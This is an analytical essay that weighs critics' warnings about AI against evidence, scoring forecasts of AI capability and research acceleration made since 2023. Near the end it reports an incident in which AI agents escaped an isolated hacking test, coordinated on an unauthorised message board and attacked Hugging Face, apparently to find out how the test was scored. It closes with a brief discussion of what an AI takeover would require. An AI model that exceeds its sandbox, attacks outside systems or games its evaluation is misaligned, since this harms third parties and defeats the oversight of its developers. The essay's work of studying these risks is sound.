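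Both assume that an algorithm can change what a person does or believes. Two of Zuboff's own examples suggest that this power is weak. On the day of the 2010 US elections, Facebook showed about 60 million users a reminder to vote with pictures of friends who had already voted. Their turnout was about 0.4 percentage points higher than that of users who saw no reminder. In 2012, Facebook hid some cheerful or gloomy posts from nearly 700,000 people for a week. Those who saw fewer cheerful posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand words they wrote.

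Small effects can matter when a company reaches so many people. The researchers credited the voting reminder with 340,000 extra votes, enough to decide a close election if they all went one way, though this is far from mind control. Zuboff also makes a good complaint about the second experiment, that Facebook tried to alter people's moods without asking them, which holds however small the effect was.

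Advertising experiments provide similar evidence. Sandra Matz and colleagues reported in 2017 that advertisements matched to people's personalities, as inferred from their Facebook likes, led to up to 50% more purchases than mismatched ones. This resembles what Cambridge Analytica promised, but even a large relative increase meant very few extra sales. In the cosmetics experiment, the advertisements reached about 3.1 million people and produced 390 purchases. Other researchers objected that Facebook's software had chosen which users saw each version, so the groups may have differed from the start.

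For politics, the best evidence comes from Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 US Election*. In an experiment with about 63,000 users, they removed political advertisements from the feeds of a randomly chosen group for six weeks. This had no detectable effect on turnout, political knowledge, polarisation or opinions of the candidates. The two parties' advertisements may have cancelled each other out, and the experiment doesn't cover ordinary posts, but if the advertisements could control minds, removing them should have had some detectable effect.

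Targeted advertising can make a lot of money without controlling anyone. Showing running shoes to someone already shopping for them is worth more to a shop than showing them to everybody.

Doctorow thinks that critics who exaggerate this power help to sell it. In Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced*, he imagines a Facebook salesman asking for 40% more per advertisement and telling the customer to listen to the critics, who will confirm that Mark Zuckerberg is "Cyber Rasputin". The customer would often struggle to check this against their own sales figures. Randall Lewis and Justin Rao analysed 25 large advertising experiments in 2015 and found that sales vary so much from person to person that even a test on millions of customers often can't distinguish a very profitable campaign from a losing one. Advertisers may therefore have to rely on reputation, which makes Doctorow's story plausible,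 but he gives no example of an advertiser who paid more because of what a critic said.

### AI disinformation and elections

When ChatGPT came out, many commentators feared for the elections of 2024, when countries with about half the world's population would vote. They expected language models and image generators to change the results by producing lies that were more numerous, more convincing or better tailored to each voter.

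Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier (2023) answered each of these points before the elections, in *Misinformation reloaded?*. They argued that more false stories would make little difference because such stories were already plentiful, most people saw few of them, and those who did see them tended to go looking for them. Better fakes would add little because a crude photograph with a false caption already worked. Tailored messages would need detailed data about each voter and a way to reach them, and earlier research had found that tailoring had limited effects.

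The elections mostly bore them out. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found only 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections of 2024, and no evidence that any of it changed a result. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 political deepfakes from that year's elections around the world. Half had no deceptive purpose, and most of the others would have been cheap to make without AI. These counts leave out fakes that nobody noticed, especially written ones, and it is hard to prove that something had no effect. Even so, people who announced in 2023 that AI would decide elections had gone well beyond the evidence.

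The claim that AI isn't very persuasive has held up less well. In a British experiment published in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with 19 language models. Tailoring the arguments to the person added less than one percentage point to the change in opinion, as Simon and his colleagues would have expected. But training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, mostly by getting it to make more factual claims. The more persuasive models also got more of their facts wrong.

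In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported a stronger result in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Donations are better evidence than survey answers because they cost people money.

A chatbot that can persuade people in conversation can't necessarily decide an election, because it also has to reach enough voters. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 voter in 500 discusses the election with a chatbot, and that it changes the votes of 5 in every 100 who do. It then changes 1 vote in 10,000. In 2023 it was reasonable to assume that propagandists would struggle to find an audience. But a great many people now talk to commercial chatbots every day, so a company that wanted to influence its users, or a government that pressured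 the company, would already have an audience. Anyone who warns about this today can also cite experiments on what the systems can do. It would be a mistake to call the warning criti-hype because similar ones were premature in 2023.

### Emotion recognition

Companies that sell emotion recognition make sweeping claims about it. Sharma quotes Faception, an Israeli firm that says it can tell from a photograph of someone's face whether they are a terrorist, and that its method is "objective like blood testing". In 2018 the European Union began testing a border system that was supposed to catch liars from tiny facial movements. Critics like Senator Merkley, who fear that such software will pick people out with extreme accuracy, accept this kind of claim.

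The evidence against emotion-recognition software comes mainly from a review of the research on facial expressions that the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues published in 2019. Software could read anger from a scowl only if angry people scowled most of the time and people who scowled were angry. The reviewers found that neither holds well enough. Angry adults scowled only about 30% of the time, and people also scowl when they are concentrating, confused or suffering from indigestion. Expressions also vary between cultures. More training data wouldn't fix this, because the face often doesn't carry the information the software needs.

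Sharma therefore calls the task impossible, while admitting that many people in research, industry and the general public see "a hurdle, not a wall". The evidence supports Sharma about reading feelings from a face alone, but it applies less to software that also has a person's words. A language model may well recognise that someone who writes "I'm furious with my landlord" is angry, as any reader would, so critics should specify which product can't work.

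Some critics have questioned whether the technology works at all. Meredith Whittaker, then at the AI Now Institute, told a congressional hearing in 2020 that it lacked scientific support and resembled "discredited pseudoscience of the past". Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon called it "bunk science" in 2023. Neither remark would help sell the technology. The few American state and local laws that cover such tools in hiring mostly require companies to notify applicants and check for bias, according to Sharma. Software that is equally inaccurate for everyone could pass a bias check.

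A government could also want the software even if it doesn't work. Doctorow told Salon that AI suits mass surveillance because the people who order it may not care whether it's accurate. If the aim is to frighten everyone into obedience, punishing innocent people at random may achieve that. He thinks the most dangerous use of AI in war so far has been as an "accountability sink", which lets people blame the machine for attacks they wanted to make anyway. Police could use emotion recognition in the same way. Merkley could have warned about the same police at the same protest without suggesting that the software can tell a dissident from a tourist.

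### Mass job loss

In his 2026 book, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, Doctorow applies the charge to the fear of unemployment. He argues that investors pay far more for a growing company than for one that has stopped growing, because a share is a claim on future profits. A company that already dominates its market therefore needs a story about the next market it will grow into. In a lecture that Willison (2025) excerpted, Doctorow said AI companies tell investors that employers will replace workers with AI, keep half of the workers' salaries and give the other half to the AI company.

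People who warn that AI will take all the jobs face the same charge. In Red Pepper's *Cory Doctorow* (2026), an interview by Paula Lacey, Doctorow says that people who fret about this, or about AI becoming God, are "adding to the hype" that helps companies raise money. Jacobin's *Cory Doctorow on the Right — and Wrong — Way to Criticize AI* sums up his view that worrying about whether AI can do your job is "a blind alley".

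Doctorow (2026) argues in *Kickstarting "The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI"* that a chatbot can't do your job, but a salesman can convince your boss to fire you and install one anyway. Workers can therefore be right to fear losing their jobs even if the machine does those jobs badly. A union that warns of layoffs is spreading criti-hype only if it accepts that the chatbot will do the work as well as its members did.

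Doctorow also makes generous claims about what AI can do. In the same summary of the book, he writes that AI is "really good" at working out how much each customer can be made to pay, and better than humans at finding ways to steal wages undetected. Those claims may be accurate, since setting prices from millions of records is the kind of statistical work computers do well. But by his own standard, he needs evidence both that AI fails at whatever workers do and that it succeeds at whatever bad employers want.

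Doctorow offers some evidence that the products disappoint. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics Enshittification Comes for AI* reports that he cites an MIT study in which 95% of commercial AI projects had no measurable effect on profits. That is a fair warning to a company about to spend millions on a chatbot. But the study dates from 2025 and measured profits soon after adoption, which doesn't show whether the software could do the work, since companies can waste a capable tool. Doctorow also told Red Pepper that revenue had "yet to materialise" to match the $1.4 trillion committed to infrastructure. This goes too far, because Sherwood News reported OpenAI's finance chief as saying that the company's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025. It would be more accurate to say that the revenue was small compared with the spending.

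*Cory Doctorow Is Making Peace With AI* (Washington Monthly, 2026) reports that Doctorow expects no mass unemployment and doubts that AI agents will spread as far as the hype suggests. One of his reasons is that an agent that books the cheapest flight has to compare everyone's prices, and companies don't want outsiders collecting theirs. This is a stronger argument than one about what chatbots can't do, because it would still apply if the agents worked perfectly. The technology writer Daniel Miessler thinks Doctorow is badly wrong about the future. In *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk*, he argues that most jobs are going away permanently, especially once robots arrive, and that telling people to fight the hype is the wrong advice.

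Each of them can find some support in employment records. The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen use data from a large American payroll company. In August 2025 they reported a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service. In their August 2026 update, employment among young workers in such jobs was 19% below that of their peers, though the title begins "No Widespread Displacement". *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records and found no significant effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT appeared.

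These results can be reconciled. Suppose, for illustration, that young workers in the most exposed jobs make up 2% of all workers. If employers cut that group by 19%, total employment would fall by only about 0.4%, which could easily be hidden by ordinary fluctuations. The Danish data also stop in 2024, before the current models. So AI may have made some jobs harder for beginners to get without yet causing mass unemployment, and anyone who says mass unemployment is already under way is exaggerating.

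It isn't certain that AI caused the fall among young Americans. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology firms had hired too many people during the pandemic, though the Stanford researchers tried to allow for changes affecting whole firms. Even proof that AI caused the fall wouldn't refute Doctorow, because employers who wrongly believed AI could do the work would also lay people off. To find out whether AI could do the work, researchers would need to follow firms after the cuts and see whether the same work still got done, at the same quality, or whether the firms quietly hired people back.

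### Criticising systems for failing

Raji and colleagues recommend asking whether a system works before asking anything else about it. A government should weigh the system's benefits against its drawbacks only if it works, because a product that doesn't work shouldn't be on sale. They sort failures by where they arise. The task may be impossible, like reading criminality from a face. Engineers may have designed or built the system badly, or it may break down once people use it in conditions its makers didn't expect. It may also do something useful but much less than the seller claimed.

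In one of their cases, a tenant-screening tool from RealPage wrongly flagged Davone Jackson as having an arrest record. He lost his chance of low-income housing and spent nearly a year in a small motel room with his nine-year-old daughter. Describing this error doesn't advertise the tool, because landlords don't want one that confuses one tenant with another. Attacking tenant screening as a system that knows everything about the poor would have made it sound attractive to some landlords.

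This kind of criticism is also easier to prove. Outsiders can compare the flags with court records and count the mistakes without settling what privacy is worth. Existing laws can help. Sharma points out that the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, has warned companies not to claim that an AI product can do more than the technology allows. Drug and device regulators already expect makers to show that a product performs as promised.

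Evidence of failure isn't always enough for critics to stop a project, though. In another of Raji and colleagues' cases, New York's transport authority piloted facial recognition with a reported error rate of 100%, and went ahead with the programme anyway. Officials may have hoped the software would improve, or cared more about appearing to do something.

### When the systems start to work

Facial recognition did improve. In tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the best software failed to find the right photograph in 4% of searches in 2014. By 2018, it failed in 0.2% of searches of a collection of 26.6 million photographs. A critic who had opposed the technology only for its mistakes would have had to withdraw much of the objection just as the software became more useful for tracking people at protests.

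The mistakes haven't gone away. Porcha Woodruff's arrest came five years after those tests. Police photographs are often blurred, and a search can turn up a lookalike if the wanted person isn't in the database. Better software can reduce such errors, but the objection that the police shouldn't be able to identify everyone in a crowd would remain. Critics who want their case to hold as the software improves need to say both that it fails now and that using a perfect version would still be wrong, if that is what they think. The second claim isn't criti-hype, because it is a conditional warning and doesn't imply that a perfect version exists.

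The same problem affects criticism of language models. Raji and colleagues' cases all predate ChatGPT, and many involve software that scored or classified people, so nobody can infer from them how often a model released in 2026 will fail at writing code or persuading a donor. Critics should still start by asking whether a model works, but they have to accept the answer and ask again when the next model comes out.

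Emotion recognition is the easiest of the four to attack in this way, because the problem is with human faces. The claim that a chatbot can't do your job is much less secure, because it depends on the job and the model, and may be true one year and false the next. Doctorow partly protects himself by emphasising whom the machine serves. He defines a centaur as someone who chooses to use a machine as an assistant, like a driver with a lane-drift warning, and a reverse centaur as someone who has to assist the machine. Ethics Unwrapped gives his example of Amazon delivery drivers, who must sign into at least nine apps and drive while AI tools continuously score them. Better scoring software might make the drivers' day worse.

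### A reply from an AI safety reader

Doctorow also rejects the fear of superintelligence, which he describes as the idea that we might teach a "word-guessing program" so many words that it wakes up as a vengeful god. An admirer who had just finished a short course on AI safety wrote a critical review of the book. The reviewer disclosed that an OpenAI model had drafted the section with the technical argument.

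That section makes two main points. First, a machine can be dangerous without being conscious. A virus isn't conscious, and a corporation may not be either, yet Doctorow has spent much of his career describing the harm that corporations do. Second, language models have improved fairly predictably as developers have used more data and computing power. The review acknowledges that this doesn't prove the trend will lead to superintelligence, but a critic who is certain it won't should explain where the trend will stop. A bubble in AI shares doesn't explain that, because investors also lost fortunes in the railway and internet bubbles, even though both technologies worked.

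A company's product drafted this argument that the company's products will keep improving, which is a little awkward. Readers have good reason to check the argument, and they can, because the research on how performance grows with data and computing power is public. They can assess the point about consciousness without data. Doctorow's better arguments, about share prices and salesmen, concern why people make claims for AI, and would be just as good if some of those claims were true.

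The reviewer agrees with much of what Doctorow says about present-day AI, and thinks that people worried about catastrophe should take up his idea of reverse centaurs. Doctorow told Red Pepper that workers who merely oversee an AI system gradually lose the ability to catch its mistakes. If AI systems stay mediocre, more bad decisions will go unnoticed, and if they become very capable, the people supposed to keep them under control will have forgotten how.

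## Checking the warners' capability claims against progress since 2023

Many of the claims that critics have called hype are now old enough to check. To check one fairly, a reader needs to know when it was made and whether it was about the systems of that time or later ones. The reader can then identify the ability the claim implies and compare it with a later measurement.

Hype can still come true, so some claims need one score for the evidence at the time and another for the outcome. The same scoring applies to sceptics, since "AI can't do this" is also a claim about capability. Famous claims aren't a random sample, so scoring them can't show which side is right more often.

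### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known measurement of progress comes from METR, a non-profit research group. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues at METR (2025) timed skilled people on a set of software tasks and had AI models attempt the same ones. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled people. METR publishes current figures for this and a stricter 80% horizon in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

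To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to each model's results. If a task takes a person time t, the model's chance of success is roughly

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half for any β. For an 80% chance, (t/h)^β must equal one quarter, so if β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

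METR (2026) estimated in January that the 50% horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours that spring. From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview, the horizon doubled more than eight times in three years, or once every four to five months. Ziegler and colleagues had found that it doubled about every seven months since 2019.

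The figures are less exact than they look. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both multiply the horizon by ten. Most of the rise from GPT-4 to OpenAI's o1, which reached about 40 minutes in December 2024, falls within that easier range, but the later rise is above it.

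METR was running out of tasks hard enough to measure the best models. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and its confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. According to Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, METR's David Rein stressed that the latest measurements were very noisy. In March, METR (2026) estimated that errors in its figures for how long tasks take people might justify cutting the best models' horizons by about 30%, and it couldn't rule out 60%. Even a 60% cut would leave Mythos Preview's horizon above six hours, more than a hundred times GPT-4's.

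Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people. A computer can score every task, few tasks penalize mistakes, and none requires working with anyone else. These are good reasons not to interpret a 16-hour horizon as the ability to do two days of someone's job. They matter less for comparing GPT-4 with Mythos Preview, because METR tested both on the same kind of task.

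Scores on two other tests rose even faster. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. The best model solved about 5% of them in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% in September 2026. In between, Epoch AI found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and corrected the set, but the errors can't account for most of a rise that large. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar environments that a player has to work out without instructions, and people can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best score was 0.5% in March 2026, 30% in July and 63% in September. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with extra software that OpenAI had designed to manage its memory, but the foundation treats 63% as the fair comparison and does not claim that the model is AGI.

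### What the warners claimed

When the Future of Life Institute wrote in March 2023 that AI systems were "becoming human-competitive at general tasks", the newest system was GPT-4. Even in software, one of language models' strongest areas, GPT-4 failed about half the time at tasks that would take a person three or four minutes. It could compete with people at answering short questions on many subjects, but most jobs also require longer tasks. Kapoor and Narayanan were right to call the claim hype. The word "becoming" proved more accurate, because AI did improve quickly afterward, but the exam scores the institute relied on were weak evidence that it would.

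Musk, who signed the letter, did worse with his prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* rates this "mostly false", but notes that it is hard to grade because models are much better at some things than at others. It also includes failed predictions by people who weren't warning about AI danger, such as one that a model would probably solve a million-dollar mathematics problem that year.

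"AI 2027", published in April 2025, is much easier to check because it describes month by month how AI companies might automate their own research and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, co-author Eli Lifland said the team had wanted the story to be as plausible as that much detail allowed. The story's dates were close to what the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, then considered the median outcome.

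The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each numerical prediction, it estimated how fast the real world had moved compared with the AI 2027 scenario. If AI took 18 months to make the progress the scenario allowed 12 months for, the pace would be 12/18, or 67%. The group put the overall pace at about 65%. Averaging every prediction equally would have given 75%, but nearly half the predictions were about computing power, so the group averaged the categories instead.

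Their worst miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems. They predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The test was partly at fault. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that it had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% had faulty checks that rejected correct answers. That is about 82 of the 500, so a model that solved everything else would have scored about 84%. The forecasters did better on revenue. They predicted $18 billion a year for the leading company, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion.

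The grade also depends on which forecast counts. The authors found that 80% time horizons were growing at 104% of the pace implied by their underlying model, but only 66% of the pace in their published graph, which contained an error. The lower figure is fairer because readers saw the graph. Later in 2026 the authors raised their overall estimate to between 70% and 90%. By then they had also stopped counting some old predictions, including their worst miss, on benchmarks in mid-2025, which may explain part of the increase.

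Kokotajlo had an unusually good record before this. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* finds only a few errors in his 2021 forecast of the next five years. American limits on chip exports and an AI victory over people at the board game Diplomacy both came sooner than he predicted, and the rise in AI-generated propaganda he expected didn't materialise. He had overestimated what people would do with the technology, as many commentators did before the 2024 elections.

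The story's central prediction, superintelligence by the end of 2027, isn't due yet. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding to mid-2028. That is earlier than his estimate of late 2029 from a few months before, but still later than in the story.

Dario Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within a year. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. By that measure, the share was still below 90% fourteen months after his prediction, even at the company that makes Claude. Amodei was too early, but much closer than anyone who expected little change, because Claude's share had been in the low single digits before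 February 2025.

Dario Amodei's forecast about jobs is harder to score. In May 2025 he told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and he gave the same range again in January 2026. The range should be counted from the first date, which puts its end in 2030, because a forecast that restarts every year can never be proved wrong. Employment data so far show trouble for young workers in jobs exposed to AI, but nothing close to a loss of half.

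Anthropic predicted in 2025 that "powerful AI", meaning systems that match top experts in most fields, would arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for naming a date, but puts the chance of the prediction coming true at about 6%.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Many warnings depend on AI being able to improve AI, which may make progress too fast for people to supervise. "AI 2027" predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would make software research at the leading company 1.9 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Its critics thought no such speedup was happening. The July 2025 commentary for Brookings found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of a human technician. El Louadi wrote in November 2025 that the record showed no acceleration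 from self-improvement.

METR published a report on 5 November 2026 after investigating inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), the company's models had been improving since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training wasn't the cause. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives a wider range for the true speed-up, 1.3 to 3 times, and reports METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80% of it.

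If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed, AI alone raised the rate to about 1.7 times the old one. This isn't quite the measure "AI 2027" predicted, because the old rate already included some help from AI. At the end of 2025, its authors had graded their prediction about research speed as behind schedule, but ten months later it looked about right for one company. Several well-informed people had expected less. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

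METR has criticized Anthropic's claims before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report in which the company argued that the risk from automated research was low, and found the conclusion poorly supported. But the new finding has weaknesses. METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of an index based on test scores, which covers only work that is easy to score. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence about AI's share from the public version, including what METR found most convincing, so outsiders have to take the 80% figure largely on trust. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that rising spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration.

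Anthropic's staff claimed far more than METR measured. Those using the best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In an earlier METR trial, experienced programmers took longer on tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. But a researcher could also write code 12 times as fast and still wait just as long for an experiment to run, which would help explain why the company as a whole only doubled its speed.

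OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time when writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

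AI agents do worst at tasks that require deciding what is worth doing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that they added longer and more open-ended tasks and found some abilities still growing exponentially. But when models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

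An experiment from the summer gave a similar result. Volunteers competing to train a small language model as fast as possible had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on that. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made gains of about 1% and 1.5%, and two older models made no real gains. These results were far from AI redesigning itself, though the volunteers had already found the easy improvements and stronger models have appeared since.

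The Brookings claim about a human technician is therefore out of date. El Louadi was wrong about acceleration, at least at Anthropic. But METR dates the change to the month before he finished writing, so he could hardly have known. He was right that no system had improved itself without people directing the work, and this is still true.

### What the sceptics claimed

The Brookings commentary claimed more broadly that building ever larger models had "hit a wall", so language models were no longer improving exponentially as they had in 2022 and 2023. It was partly right about size. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that no company trained a model substantially larger than GPT-4.5 in the rest of 2025. But it was wrong about the rate of improvement, because companies found other ways to improve their models, such as training them to reason at length before answering. Between December 2024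 and August 2025, the best time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 214. METR had published its first results in March, so the evidence against a slowdown was available when the commentary appeared.

The Brookings commentary was more accurate about where the gains were, noting that they were concentrated in science, mathematics, logic and coding, where a computer can check the answer and use the result in training. Sixteen months later, METR's staff found much the same pattern.

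El Louadi cited scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, as evidence of diminishing returns. The yearly gain shrank from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while research spending rose steeply. But by then the best models answered about nine in ten questions correctly, so the gains had to shrink. Scores on a harder exam would have been more informative. On FrontierMath Tier 4, for example, scores rose by more than 90 points in the fourteen months from July 2025.

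Marcus's record is mixed. In the spring of 2025, he ridiculed a forecast in *The latest AI scaling graph* that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on "most >1hr messiest cognitive tasks". When the 12 months ended, OpenAI's agents were completing 23% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks, so on that evidence he was right. That summer, as he recalls in a later essay, he wrote that he saw no sign of AI competing with human scientists and technologists except in menial work "like autocomplete for coding". That was too dismissive even then, and a year later Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code. His main forecast, that nobody would fix all the basic weaknesses of language models within two or three years, is still open.

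Officials can exaggerate failure too. After GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said the idea of imminent AGI was "now effectively proven wrong", according to Obsolete. One disappointing release couldn't prove that, and AI progressed quickly over the following year.

Forecasters who study AI closely have also tended to guess low. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with good forecasting records, said recent test results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Ajeya Cotra, who has warned about AI for years, guessed in January that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she called this much too conservative because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours.

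*My AI Predictions for 2027*, by a writer who doubts "AI 2027", sets a good example by making specific predictions to be checked at the end of 2027. One is that AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving". METR's report makes this prediction look less likely to hold, but much depends on how "meaningfully" is defined.

| Claim | About | Later measurement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is "becoming human-competitive at general tasks" (Future of Life Institute, March 2023) | Present | GPT-4's time horizon was 3.5 minutes | Exaggerated, but right about the direction |
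| AI smarter than any single human by 2025 (Musk) | Future | Uneven abilities at the end of 2025 | Mostly false |
| "AI 2027" on progress during 2025 (April 2025) | Future | About 65% of the predicted pace, in its authors' grading | Too fast |
| "AI 2027" on research being 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026 | Future | Progress at Anthropic 1.9 times its old rate, mostly due to AI | About right so far, at one company |
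| 90% of code written by AI within six months (Amodei, March 2025) | Future | Over 80% at Anthropic after 14 months | Too early |
| Half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone in one to five years (Amodei, May 2025) | Future | Period ends in 2030 | Open |
| No more exponential improvement (Brookings, July 2025) | Present | Time horizons kept doubling | False, at least for software |
| Gains concentrated where answers are easy to check (Brookings, July 2025) | Present | Models still weak at judgement in November 2026 | Right |
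| No acceleration from AI improving AI (El Louadi, November 2025) | Present | Acceleration at Anthropic since October 2025 | Probably wrong, though people still direct the work |
| AI won't do most messy hour-long tasks within a year (Marcus, spring 2025) | Future | 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks at OpenAI in March 2026 | Right, on limited evidence |
| Median expert forecasts of AI progress (Forecasting Research Institute) | Future | Recent test scores ahead of them | Probably too low |

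The warners in the table tended to expect capabilities too soon, and the sceptics tended to describe temporary limits as permanent.

### Outside the tests

A high test score is poor support for a warning if the model fails at real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their staff's use of AI to calculate that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

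Some of this gap arises because METR times skilled programmers who don't know the particular code. A specialist might be up to ten times as fast, and if the full tenfold difference applied, OpenAI's gap would shrink from a factor of 33 to about 3. The gap also depends on the 80% standard. OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of all tasks that take two to four hours, but they can't be relied on for tasks that take a quarter of an hour. Employers should care about that unreliability, but someone worried about attacks should care more about how often the agents complete the longer tasks, because an attacker who fails half the time can usually try again.

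In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack in a setting that was supposed to be isolated. METR's investigators reported that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

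One objection to the tests of Mythos Preview, that the simulated networks had no defenders, doesn't apply to this incident, because Hugging Face was a working company. No person had told the agents to attack it, so the incident is also better evidence than anything GPT-4 had done for the Future of Life Institute's other claim of 2023, that laboratories were building systems they couldn't reliably control. But one break-in doesn't establish a success rate, and this one took hundreds of agents. Hugging Face disclosed the attack within days, and OpenAI then contained its agents, so the incident falls far short of Coxon's expectation that systems would soon exist that "can hack anything".

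Biology is the clearest case of a high score that didn't carry over to practical ability. Models do well on written questions about laboratory work, and many people have warned that they could help a beginner make a biological weapon. The AI Futures Project graded its own prediction about this as on track for 2025, citing the stricter risk levels OpenAI and Anthropic had assigned to their models. Those levels are the companies' own precautions and don't show that a beginner with a chatbot can do anything new.

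Hong and colleagues tested that in a randomised trial published in February 2026. In the trial, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with only the internet and others with mid-2025 language models as well. About 5% of those with the models completed the core series, compared with about 7% of those without, and the difference wasn't significant. A claim in 2025 that a chatbot could turn a beginner into a capable laboratory worker would have gone beyond the evidence.

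The trial could have missed a moderate benefit from the models, because only about nine people completed the series. Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.6 (a large help). The novices also used models that are now more than a year old. No comparable trial with the models of 2026 has appeared, and one would be needed to support either a warning or a reassurance about today's models.

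### Why progress doesn't prove the extinction warnings

An extinction warning usually combines a claim that AI will become very capable with a claim that people will fail to control it. Higher scores support the first claim. The researcher in the earlier invented example saw a 20% chance that sufficiently capable AI would arrive and a 25% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe, for a risk of 5%. If progress since 2023 persuaded the researcher to raise the 20% to 60%, the risk would rise to 15%.

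Suppose an optimist also put the chance of capable AI at 20% but thought it would cause a catastrophe only 1% of the time. The same progress would raise the optimist's estimate of the risk from 0.2% to 0.6%. Both estimates have tripled, so the researcher's is still 25 times the optimist's. The two disagreed about whether capable AI could be controlled, which neither FrontierMath nor METR's time horizons measure. An AI company that promises investors powerful, controllable AI would also have predicted the high scores.

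The tests also don't measure everything a takeover would need. A system trying to defeat humanity would have to choose its own aims over months, notice when a plan was failing, and keep going while people tried to stop it. These abilities are close to the judgement that models still lacked in METR's November tests. Models may acquire it soon, since they have acquired much else, but that is a forecast, and their mathematics scores are only weak evidence for it.

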